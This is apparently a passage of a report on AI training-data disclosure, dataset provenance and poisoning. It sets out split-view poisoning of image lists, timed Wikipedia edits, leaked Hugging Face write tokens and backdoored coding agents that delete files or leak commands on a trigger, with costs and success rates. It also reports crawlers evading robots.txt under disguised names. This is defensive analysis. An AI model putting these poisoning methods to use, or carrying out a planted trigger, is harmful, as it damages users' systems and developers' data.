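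The state replies that it wants only factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Popular AI reports that an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November, and that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court is considering only temporary relief and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force for now, and xAI has posted a summary that lists broad groups of data, much as OpenAI's does.

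A summary published under California's law would probably confirm to someone investigating Wren that the developer uses web pages, purchased data, user chats and synthetic text, which they could have guessed. If xAI loses its case, the state could press for more detail, but it hasn't yet shown how much it will require.

### What the book lawsuits uncovered

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. A company that can describe its data as "publicly available" on a form may then have to explain under oath where it got the data. Much of this evidence stays confidential, so the public mainly learns what a judge quotes or orders unsealed.

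The clearest example is Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. According to the ruling, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated works, and in July 2022 the company copied at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Its own notice on model training refers to this last kind of material as "physical texts".

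Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, and so legal without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. To work out who was owed money, the parties listed roughly 480,000 works, and authors could search the list for their own titles. No other channel identifies individual books. The list records what Anthropic downloaded, so it doesn't show which books any particular Claude model was trained on. Alsup found that the company had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them.

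Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data. Authors sued that July in *Kadrey v. Meta*, relying on this disclosure to argue that Meta had copied their work. Discovery then produced internal messages, unsealed in January 2025, in which employees discussed using Library Genesis, a source the paper had not mentioned. Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 ruling also described downloads from Anna's Archive, a site that combines several pirate libraries.

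Meta won that ruling on fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors have since asked the judge for permission to appeal. A developer watching the case might still conclude that naming Books3 was a mistake. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published in the month the authors sued, named none of its pre-training datasets. The lawsuit probably didn't cause that omission, because the paper came out so soon after the complaint, but fear of such lawsuits is an obvious reason for companies to disclose less about their training data.

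This kind of evidence is detailed but old. The public learned about Anthropic's 2021 downloads four years later. By then it was too late for anyone to change those copies, and the settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had taken from the two pirate libraries. An attacker can still get a rough idea of how a company behaves, for instance that it will go to great lengths to get books. Court papers can also point to current sources, but less reliably. AIAL found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, but a 2025 lawsuit by Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping users' comments from Reddit, where anyone can post. That accusation is unproven unless Reddit proves it or Anthropic admits it.

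### Does disclosure help attackers or the public?

Companies that object to these laws mostly worry about competitors and copyright claims. According to Bloomberg Government, xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", and in a later brief the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. OpenAI has opposed going further than the present laws. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that in December 2025 the company's representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The representative pointed to the growing number of partnerships between AI companies and publishers.

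The security argument is similar to xAI's, but it concerns attackers instead of rivals. An attacker with a list of crawled domains could pick out the websites that accept posts or uploads from strangers. The danger would be greater if developers also had to publish their filters, because an attacker could then test poisoned text against them before posting it, as Graf and colleagues warned.

Supporters of disclosure say the public knows too little about AI systems. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California's law. Its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control access to information about systems that are becoming part of everyday life online. California says the summaries help people compare products and identify where a system's biases might come from. The European Commission adds that rights holders can't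 enforce their rights without knowing who used their work, and that researchers need the information to study a model's limits and possible harms. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find poisoned data that the developer missed.

The current filings do little to help attackers or rights holders. An attacker can guess without them that a chatbot learned from Common Crawl, and a photographer can't tell from the phrase "publicly available data" whether a company used her pictures. The security argument applies mainly to more detailed disclosure, such as the domain list that the EU form calls for and OpenAI didn't provide.

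Such a list would help an attacker, but probably less than it seems. It would show which sites the developer collects, but not when the developer will next crawl them or which text its filters will keep, and neither law requires developers to publish those details. Much of the list would also be useless for planting text, because outsiders can't change a government archive or a newspaper's website. An attacker with enough documents may not need the list, since the simulated attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments succeeded without knowing the developer's data mix.

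Developers return to the same websites, so a record of what they have collected also helps an attacker guess what they will collect next. A disclosure rule can still help rights holders more than attackers. For domains not on the public list, the Commission encourages developers to tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular site and trained on protected works there. A newspaper could then find out about its own pages without the developer publishing its full list of sources. An attacker could pose as a site's owner, or buy a site and ask about it, but would have to ask about one domain at a time and leave a record of each request. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer can refuse any request.

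## How does reliance on open datasets expose a developer?

Even developers who won't name the websites they crawl usually admit to using public datasets, which save them the work and expense of fetching and cleaning billions of pages. But anyone else can download the same files and read how their makers put them together. If Wren's developer uses an open dataset, an attacker can study part of Wren's training data before the model exists, and may even be able to change it.

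### A few collections feed many others

Open datasets often draw on other open datasets. Wikipedia is far smaller than Common Crawl, another frequent source, but appears almost everywhere. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 Google language model. It also supplied 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a large mixed collection, and all of WikiText. A multilingual version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

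Image datasets often come from LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes huge lists of captioned pictures. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded the largest LAION lists whole. Instead they took smaller sets such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose images come almost entirely from the 2.3 billion in LAION-2B-en. A developer who mentions the smaller set therefore also reveals the larger one.

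A flaw introduced into a parent dataset passes only to datasets derived from it afterwards, which gives an attacker another reason to care when each dataset was derived.

Outsiders can often trace a dataset's ancestry from published documentation. Papers cite the datasets they use, and a dataset on Hugging Face usually has a card, a page where the publisher describes its contents and origin. Some cards are vague, so it is useful to compare the files as well. If two datasets contain the same rare strings, one probably descends from the other, or both come from a common source.

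In June 2026 Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported that it had searched Hugging Face's public datasets for credentials that still worked and found thousands. Such keys also make good tracers because they are long and random, so two people would almost never write the same one by chance. They work like canary tokens, which are markers planted to see where content travels, except that nobody planted these deliberately. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, used the keys to show how data is copied from one dataset to another.

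One of the chains leads all the way to Olmo 3:

1. Programmers leave working keys in files on GitHub.
2. The makers of The Stack, a large public collection of source code, copy those files. The Stack and its offshoots contain 51,571 different live keys.
3. Other people filter The Stack into smaller sets. One of these is Stack-Edu, which keeps code that looks useful for teaching. Two nearly identical uploads of it had all 19,977 of their live keys in common.
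4. The Allen Institute includes code from The Stack in Dolma 3, the collection it assembled to pre-train Olmo 3, and some of the same keys appear there.

An outsider can check every link without contacting anyone, because all the files are public. Chat logs spread in the same way. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects software to blockchains, into a ChatGPT conversation. That conversation became part of WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. Other people reused WildChat, and by 2026 the key was in 1,131 public datasets.

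Copying is common, even if these cases may be extreme. Ayrey found 44 per cent of the live keys in more than one dataset. Of the keys that appeared in ten or more datasets, 99.3 per cent had passed through a big scraped collection such as The Stack or Common Crawl.

One shared key is weaker evidence than many, because two teams could have copied the same GitHub file independently. The method also works only when an outsider can compare the files. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their files private, so for those models an outsider has to rely on the developer's disclosures or on statistical tests of the model's outputs.

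### Lists of web addresses

LAION's datasets give a web address and caption for each image but not the image itself, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Maintainers leave the images out partly to save storage, since the five billion in LAION-5B come to several hundred terabytes, and partly because republishing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems.

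Some open image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and the content at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone else can register it and control what appears at the old addresses. A developer who downloads the dataset later gets the new owner's picture, paired with the old picture's caption. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address.

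"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that in 2023, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, a similar list. Older lists usually had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The figure was 0.71 per cent for LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 6.5 per cent for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. New lists can also be vulnerable. $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent of COYO-700M on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed by then.

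The researchers tested whether changing a hundredth of one per cent of a dataset would be enough to affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M they replaced even less, 1,000 images or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to captions. They left the captions alone, as a real attacker would have to. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

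They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. They searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset, the only suspicious case was a speculator who had bought a domain and was showing advertisements on it. They found no such cases in LAION-400M, but a careful attacker could have gone unnoticed there, because about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed since the original release and the team could inspect only a few thousand domains.

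People were still downloading images from the lists. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, returned only error messages, and logged who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But Wikipedia announces when it takes snapshots, and when Carlini and colleagues studied the process, it went through the articles in a predictable order. Someone who changed an article shortly before its turn could get the change into the snapshot, where it would remain after editors had corrected the live page. The researchers called this frontrunning.

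"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could have got a bad edit into 6.5 per cent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. The researchers based this on Wikipedia's public record of past changes and made no edits. The estimate ignores account bans and limits on how fast a person can edit, so nobody would come close to that figure in practice. But it does show that an attacker targeting a few articles would have had a reasonable chance of success.

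Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias studied, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and in the worst case an attacker could have reached a quarter of the articles. Developers also tend to depend more on Wikipedia in these languages because there is less other text to use.

Wikipedia made up a tiny share of Olmo 3's training data, but that share still came to more than 2 billion tokens. A simple backdoor may need only a few hundred documents, which would easily fit within that amount of text.

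### How much the attacker has to find out

An attacker needs to know very little to poison an open dataset. In the split-view study, the attacker knows only the list of addresses, which the maintainer publishes. Frontrunning requires Wikipedia's snapshot schedule and edit history, which are also public. Neither attack requires a contact inside the developer's company or any knowledge of the model.

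Someone who controls an address on a published list can be sure that everyone who later downloads the whole list will fetch whatever is there, whereas text posted on an ordinary web page reaches a developer only if the developer's crawler finds it. The developer's filters may still remove what was fetched from the list.

Hiding which datasets it uses does little to protect Wren's developer from this, because an attacker can poison a popular list without knowing who uses it and wait for somebody to download it. Keeping an old copy protects the developer much better. A team that downloaded LAION-400M in 2021 and kept the files is unaffected if a domain on the list changed owners in 2023. An attacker targeting Wren in particular would therefore want to know whether its developer still uses its old copy or is about to download a new one.

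### Remedies, and who adopted them

The main defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each image, developers can compute their own after downloading and discard any image whose hash doesn't match.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested either capturing articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be captured, or delaying the snapshot's release while trusted editors correct it. The table gives their estimates of each remedy's effect and the adoption they reported in the 2024 version of the paper.

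| Remedy | Estimated effect | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash of every image | Stops any altered image, as long as the developer checks | Six datasets, including LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en |
| Take Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours | Protects about 89.5 per cent of articles | None reported |
| Hold the Wikipedia snapshot for a day before release | Editors catch 90 per cent of bad edits, against 50 per cent after five minutes | None reported |

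The team told Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, about the weakness before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it.

The hashes help only if people check them. PubFig and another old set of faces, FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. For the larger lists, the team added an optional check to img2dataset, a free tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, so most people who download these lists can protect themselves by turning on one setting. Three datasets released in 2023, after the researchers had first published their warning, still had no hashes.

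Checking hashes also excludes harmless images. Conceptual Captions 3M began with 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. A developer who required exact matches would discard 1.8 million images to keep out a handful of bad ones, or possibly none. Hashes that tolerate small changes would save most of these, but an attacker can design a bad image that still matches. A hash also protects only the version the maintainer had when computing it, so if a maintainer adds hashes years after building the list, some may belong to pictures that have already changed.

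Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to correct them. The researchers suggest that developers could accept a caption for an image only if many different websites agree on it. This would stop an attacker with one domain, but the operator of a large network of sites, such as Pravda, could publish the same caption on many of them.

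Progress since then is hard to measure. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI, cites the 2023 work and still says that the security of web-scale datasets "will need to become a priority".

### Working keys inside the datasets

An attacker with the right key could change the dataset itself, instead of changing web pages and waiting for someone to copy them.

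Truffle Security set out to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face. Its scan covered 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The real total is probably higher, because the scan finished cleanly for only about 670,000 of the 815,000 repositories.

Most of these credentials had no direct connection with training data. They included 8,594 database logins and 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects. But 787 were access tokens for Hugging Face, and 237 of those had write access, which lets the holder change files in an account. Seventy gave administrator rights over an organisation. Only about one in a thousand of the credentials could therefore be used to alter datasets.

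Some of the credentials belonged to people in sensitive positions. Ayrey describes an administrator of several organisations that publish pre-training data, who had left a token with write access in one of their datasets. Upload tokens also turned up in datasets from a data-labelling company and from researchers at two AI labs. An attacker with such a token could replace files in a collection that developers already trusted. Truffle Security changed nothing and used the credentials only to confirm that they worked and to see what they gave access to, but nobody knows whether someone less careful had found them earlier.

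GitHub tokens could offer a slower route. The scan found 223 with full write access to code repositories, and collections like The Stack are copies of such repositories. An attacker could plant code in a respected project and wait for the next collector to copy it, though the project's own programmers might well notice.

The hashes that protect against expired domains may not stop a dishonest maintainer or an attacker who has broken into the maintainer's account. Carlini and colleagues assumed that neither threat was present. An attacker who can rewrite a dataset's files can usually rewrite the hashes stored next to them. A developer can guard against this by keeping its own record of the hashes, or by always downloading the exact version it has already inspected.

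Leaked tokens are an old problem on Hugging Face. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Lasso began looking for them in November 2023 and found 1,681 valid ones on Hugging Face and GitHub. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write access. Lasso's count can't be compared with Truffle Security's newer figure of 237 to show a trend, because Truffle Security looked only inside datasets, while Lasso also searched GitHub.

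Hugging Face has since partnered with Truffle Security, whose scanner now checks every upload to a public repository. When the scanner finds a working credential, Hugging Face emails the person who uploaded it. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, it also cancels exposed Hugging Face tokens automatically. Other owners have to act on the email, and many evidently don't. Deleting the file isn't enough, because anyone with a copy can use the key until the owner cancels it. The Infura key, for example, would have remained in 1,130 other datasets.

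An intruder may also get in without a leaked token. Elastic, a security company, reports that an attacker who breached Hugging Face's own systems in 2026 gained access to material in five datasets. Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing services.

### Poisoned examples for coding agents

Post-training datasets can teach a model to take actions as well as write text. A coding agent, for example, learns from records of programming tasks in which another model opened files and ran commands. If some of those records are malicious, the agent may learn to run the wrong command on a user's computer.

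In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a trained model, can make coding agents run an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*).

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, measures the danger from poisoned checkpoints. The team trained two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family to act as coding agents. The clean training data was about 2,400 programming tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. The team added poisoned versions of some tasks so that the agent would carry out a harmful action when it encountered a certain trigger. These actions included deleting the user's files and leaking every command the user typed.

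The team then tested the agents on held-out tasks of the kind they had trained on, and on five well-known software projects they hadn't seen.

| Poisoned tasks for every 100 clean ones | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The first row covers tests of only one harmful action, leaking commands, while the other rows cover three. Even so, the difference between the last two columns shows that an agent can learn a backdoor that works on familiar tasks and almost never fires on others. Both attackers and defenders can therefore misjudge a backdoor if they test it on the wrong tasks.

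Further training on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. In the smaller model, its success rate was 95 per cent before this training and 96 per cent afterwards. The training did repair most of the damage that poisoning had done to the model's ordinary performance. On one test of terminal skills, the poisoned model afterwards scored 35.6 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the clean original, so somebody choosing a model by its scores might have preferred the poisoned one. The larger model's ordinary performance recovered less completely.

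These figures apply more directly to downloaded models than to open datasets, because Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. They didn't test an attacker who adds poisoned examples to a public dataset that a developer then unknowingly trains on. If the same proportions applied, that attacker would need at least one poisoned task for every ten clean ones, and probably many more. This would be hard in a large dataset with many contributors, but easy in one the attacker had published under an innocent name, provided a developer used it without mixing in much other data.

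The proportions may not carry over, though, and dilution may be a poor defence, because extra clean examples made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a plausible attack in which someone contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust. Other people might then copy those examples into new datasets, as they did with WildChat's conversations. A developer that avoided the original dataset could still receive the poisoned examples through one of these later datasets, and might not recognise the connection unless it had traced where the data came from.

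Backdoors are hard to catch after training because ordinary tests rarely trigger them, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. Hu and colleagues also found that post-training on clean data can't be relied on to remove them.

That makes it more important to know where the examples came from before using them. Records of a dataset's origins, together with signatures and hashes, let a developer confirm who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer still can't confirm that the publisher was honest, so a dataset with a valid signature may be poisoned. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that provenance records improve transparency but don't establish that a system will behave safely.

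## What can website owners learn from the crawlers that visit them?

Anyone can download and study an open dataset. A developer that crawls the web itself publishes no such dataset, but every site it visits records the visit. These records show a website's owner which crawlers collect its pages, how often, and under what names. It is much harder to learn what happens to the pages afterwards, though researchers have recently traced some of them into chatbots' answers by showing each visitor a slightly different version.

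### What a server log records

When a program requests a page, the web server normally logs the time, the page, the program's user agent and its IP address (the number that identifies its internet connection). The site's owner can look up which network the address belongs to, such as Google's or a home broadband provider's.

If a site's log shows a crawler called WrenBot on the first night of every month, coming from a network registered to Wren's developer, the owner learns that the developer collects the site and roughly when it will return. Someone planning to plant text would want to know both. Some crawlers visit more often. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that crawlers such as GPTBot sometimes revisit changing pages several times a day. The paper also groups these crawlers with simple download tools that can't run JavaScript.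 An owner can check whether a particular crawler runs JavaScript by looking in the log for requests for files that only a script would load.

A crawler's visit doesn't mean that the page will be used to train a model. The developer's filters may still discard it, or the developer may want it for another purpose. Fayolle and colleagues distinguish crawlers that collect training data from programs that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks a question, and from agents that operate a web browser on someone's behalf.

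Some companies use a differently named crawler for each job. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for pages it fetches at a user's request. These names let a website owner count each kind of visit separately, as *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) did for every page of one website.

Other companies' crawler names are less informative. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up test sites and found that Meta used the same two names whether it was collecting training data or fetching a page for its assistant. Meta's documentation gave a separate name for the assistant, but that name never appeared. An owner who finds "Meta-ExternalAgent" in a log therefore can't tell whether Meta fetched the page for training or to answer one user's question.

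### Missing and false names

The user agent is only text that the visitor sends, so any program can call itself GPTBot or Chrome. Some AI companies publish no crawler names, and the lists that volunteers maintain contain mistakes.

A website owner can often detect a crawler that gives a false name by checking which network it connects from. If a visitor identifies itself as Googlebot but comes from a home broadband connection, it almost certainly isn't Google's. This check doesn't work on a crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser, because real browsers connect from all kinds of networks. Crawler operators can also rent proxy servers, which hide the origin of requests by sending them through other people's connections.

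Fingerprinting is harder to fool. Before a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of the list depend on the software. A scraper that calls itself Chrome may send a list that Chrome never would. Fayolle and colleagues built test sites with various defences and visited them using 12 tools, including six AI agents. Some agents got past every defence. But by combining details of the network, the request and the browser, the team could tell all six agents from human visitors and from each other. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. A fingerprint identifies software but may not reveal who is running it, because many companies may use the same software.

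Under a newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, as ChatGPT's agent already does. A valid signature rules out an impostor, but operators who want to stay anonymous can leave their crawlers' requests unsigned.

False names also undermine robots.txt, in which owners set rules for each crawler by name. Seven of the crawlers that visited Liu's test sites unprompted obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. Bytespider read the file but ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers the team tested, 20 never requested it. Few owners seem to set rules for AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 467 mentioned no AI crawler. Anyone can read these files, so an attacker can see which sites disallow training crawlers and avoid planting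 anything there.

### A different page for every visitor

Website owners can't tell from their logs which chatbot, if any, ends up using a page. To find out, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built sites about invented people and companies and gave each visitor different details (*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*). They then looked for these details in chatbots' answers. When a chatbot repeated one, they could look up which visitor had received it.

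Suppose someone investigating Wren publishes a page about a fictional potter. The site serves one version to the crawler WrenBot and another to FinderBot, a search engine's crawler.

| Detail on the page | Version for WrenBot | Version for FinderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Home town | Ostley | Calder Bay |
| Teacher | Ivo Renn | Petra Lowe |
| First exhibition | The Glass Barn | The Kiln Rooms |

The owner then asks Wren about the potter. If Wren answers that she comes from Calder Bay and studied with Petra Lowe, the information came through the search engine, even though WrenBot also visited the site. If Wren mentions only Calder Bay, that could be a guess. If it gives both details and adds that she first exhibited at The Glass Barn, there is good evidence for FinderBot, but the single detail pointing to WrenBot is too little to count. The owner can't tell from any of these answers what Wren's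 developer did with WrenBot's copy, which could be in a training set.

Seiden's team did this with 20 websites, each with a new domain and ten markers. They counted requests as one visitor if both the user agent and the network matched, and showed returning visitors the same version as before. They also submitted the sites to Google, Bing and the smaller search engine Brave. Each site had an average of 592 different visitors during the study.

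After two months, the team asked 22 chatbots about each site. They told the chatbots to search the web, then asked whether other versions of the site existed. In one session, ChatGPT said that an invented painter had grown up in Larrymouth and studied at Malawi College. The site had generated those details for one visitor.

### The odds of a coincidence

The team counted a visitor as a source for a chatbot if the chatbot's answers contained at least two of that visitor's markers. More formally, T is the number of the visitor's markers in the chatbot's answers, and W is the number of sites they came from:

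match if T ≥ 2 and W ≥ 1

The researchers also discarded as ambiguous 928 of the 2,325 markers they found in the first round. Most of the discarded markers were numbers. A chatbot that mentions 2024, for example, may only be giving its own knowledge cut-off.

If a marker has 1,000 possible values, a chatbot that invents an answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the value given to one particular visitor. The chance of matching two is 1 in a million, which is the study's estimate. The smallest set of values actually had 4,761 entries, which lowers the chance of two matches to about 1 in 23 million.

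However, those figures are for a visitor chosen in advance, and a match with any of a site's 592 visitors would have counted. That raises the chance of a false match to about 1 in 38,000. A chatbot that invented all ten details would have 45 pairs of answers that could match, so its chance would be about 1 in 850 for each site. With 20 sites, 22 chatbots and several rounds of questions, one or two false matches would be possible in the worst case. Invented names also tend to be common, which makes coincidences more likely.

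This hardly affects the main results, because most matches had far more than two markers. In the first round, only two matches had the minimum of two, and both were for Solar, a chatbot from the Korean company Upstage. The table shows one of these matches with some more typical ones.

| Chatbot | Visitor whose markers it repeated | Markers | Sites, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | A browser calling itself Chrome | 129 | 19 |
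| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | 110 | 17 |
| Qwen | Googlebot | 103 | 20 |
| Claude | Brave's search crawler | 88 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | OAI-SearchBot | 68 | 11 |
| Solar | A browser calling itself Firefox | 2 | 1 |

### What the chatbots repeated

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots repeated markers. The other four, including DeepSeek, repeated none and often answered that they could find no such person or company.

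The paper's text says that ten of the 18 chatbots returned content the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, but its detailed results list 11. Nine of those relied on another company's search engine, while Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini used their own. The visitors that identified themselves as Googlebot came from Google's network. Brave doesn't publish its network, but the team found matching markers in Brave's search results. Claude's use of Brave was already public, but nobody had publicly documented that Qwen and Perplexity returned content from Google's crawler.

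Six chatbots repeated markers that had been served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seemed to switch between many identities, including several Chinese browsers and a note-taking app. Blocking by user agent does little to stop such visitors, and the disguise also helps a developer keep its sources secret. The markers can still link a disguised visitor to a chatbot, though the chatbot's developer may have hired someone else to do the fetching.

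Next, the team took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file disallowing all crawlers. They asked the chatbots again one and two weeks later, and 12 of the 18 still returned content from both groups of sites. Chatbots can't fetch pages from an offline site, so they must have used stored copies. For the other ten sites, they may have used stored copies or ignored the file, and the experiment can't show which. The team also didn't test sites that had disallowed crawlers from the start, where a robots.txt file might work better.

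Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning the content in both cases and started again after the team restored the sites.

### Retrieval and training

These chatbots probably retrieved all the text they repeated. The sites had been online for only two months when the questions began, which is hardly enough time for a developer to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it. In the first round, no chatbot repeated a marker served to the training crawlers GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Those crawlers may still have collected the pages, because the text might not appear in a model until a later release, if at all. Seiden and colleagues also say they probably observed retrieval, and they suggest running the experiment for longer to study training.

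To test for training instead, the owner would need to record which markers the training crawler received, then wait for a model whose knowledge cut-off was later than the crawler's visit. The model would have to answer without access to the web or to stored search results. Deleting the pages wouldn't ensure this, as the offline sites showed. It would be safest to run an open-weight model on a computer disconnected from the internet. With a closed chatbot, the owner would have to trust that the setting for turning off search works.

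The test would also need controls. The owner could ask an older model, which can't have learned the markers, the same questions, and check both models' answers for decoy markers that nobody published. If the new model produced the real markers much more often than the decoys, and the old model didn't, training would be a likely explanation. The owner would still need to rule out other routes into the training set, such as a search engine's copy, which would be easier if each crawler had its own markers.

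If the model produced no markers, the owner would learn very little, because models can't recite most of what they were trained on. Giving each visitor its own version of the site makes recitation even less likely, since a marker may then appear on only one page in trillions of words. Owners can improve their chances by designing markers that models are more likely to memorize, which usually means repeating them many times.

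### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity's chatbot searches the web and cites its sources. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which about a fifth of websites use for hosting or security, ran a simpler test on it. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could read their pages even though they had blocked its crawlers.

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test by Cloudflare, which bought several new domains, kept them out of search engines, and barred all crawlers with robots.txt. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and got detailed accounts of their content.

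Cloudflare could test Perplexity without markers because hardly anyone knew the test domains existed. A visitor that arrived when Cloudflare asked Perplexity about them had probably come because of the question. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, it saw requests labeled as Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare says it identified this undeclared crawler at tens of thousands of other domains, making 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. When Cloudflare gave ChatGPT the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

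Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's requests a day. Perplexity also said that it visits a site only when a user asks a question and doesn't store the content or train on it, according to It's FOSS's *Is Perplexity a Shameless AI Company* (2025).

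The reply may well be right about the volume, because many companies could be using the same rented browsers and a fingerprint wouldn't tell them apart. It is less convincing about the test domains, because Perplexity somehow described pages that its declared crawlers couldn't reach. The dispute over those domains is partly about whether a site's ban on crawlers applies to a page fetched for one user. Cloudflare thinks it does, while Perplexity compares its visits to the user's own. Cloudflare also benefits when website owners worry about bots, because it sells tools for blocking them.

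In the first round of Seiden's study, several months later, Perplexity repeated markers shown to its declared crawler and to Googlebot, but none shown to a disguised browser. This result doesn't settle the matter, because the sites were open to everyone at the time and Perplexity had no reason to use a disguise.

### Reddit's planted post

Reddit used a marker to argue that Perplexity was getting Reddit users' posts through Google. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping services, including SerpApi. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compares the method to catching a bank robber with marked banknotes.

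Reddit says it wrote a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's chatbot was repeating its contents within hours. Reddit's complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Copyrighted Posts*, argues that this could have happened only if Perplexity or the other companies had scraped Google's search results. Because the contents appeared so quickly, the chatbot must have retrieved them rather than learned them in training, as with the journalist's hot-dog ranking. Perplexity replied that it "does not train AI models on content. Never has", according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*.

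A post that only one crawler can access gives the same information as a page with a separate version for that crawler. If Reddit's account of the access restrictions is right, the text must have passed through Google. But Reddit describes only one such post, and the test can't show who took the text from Google or how. In its request to dismiss the case, Perplexity (2026) argues that the post is a single instance, and that even if its answer drew on scraped search results, this wouldn't show that Perplexity itself had bypassed any of Google's protections.

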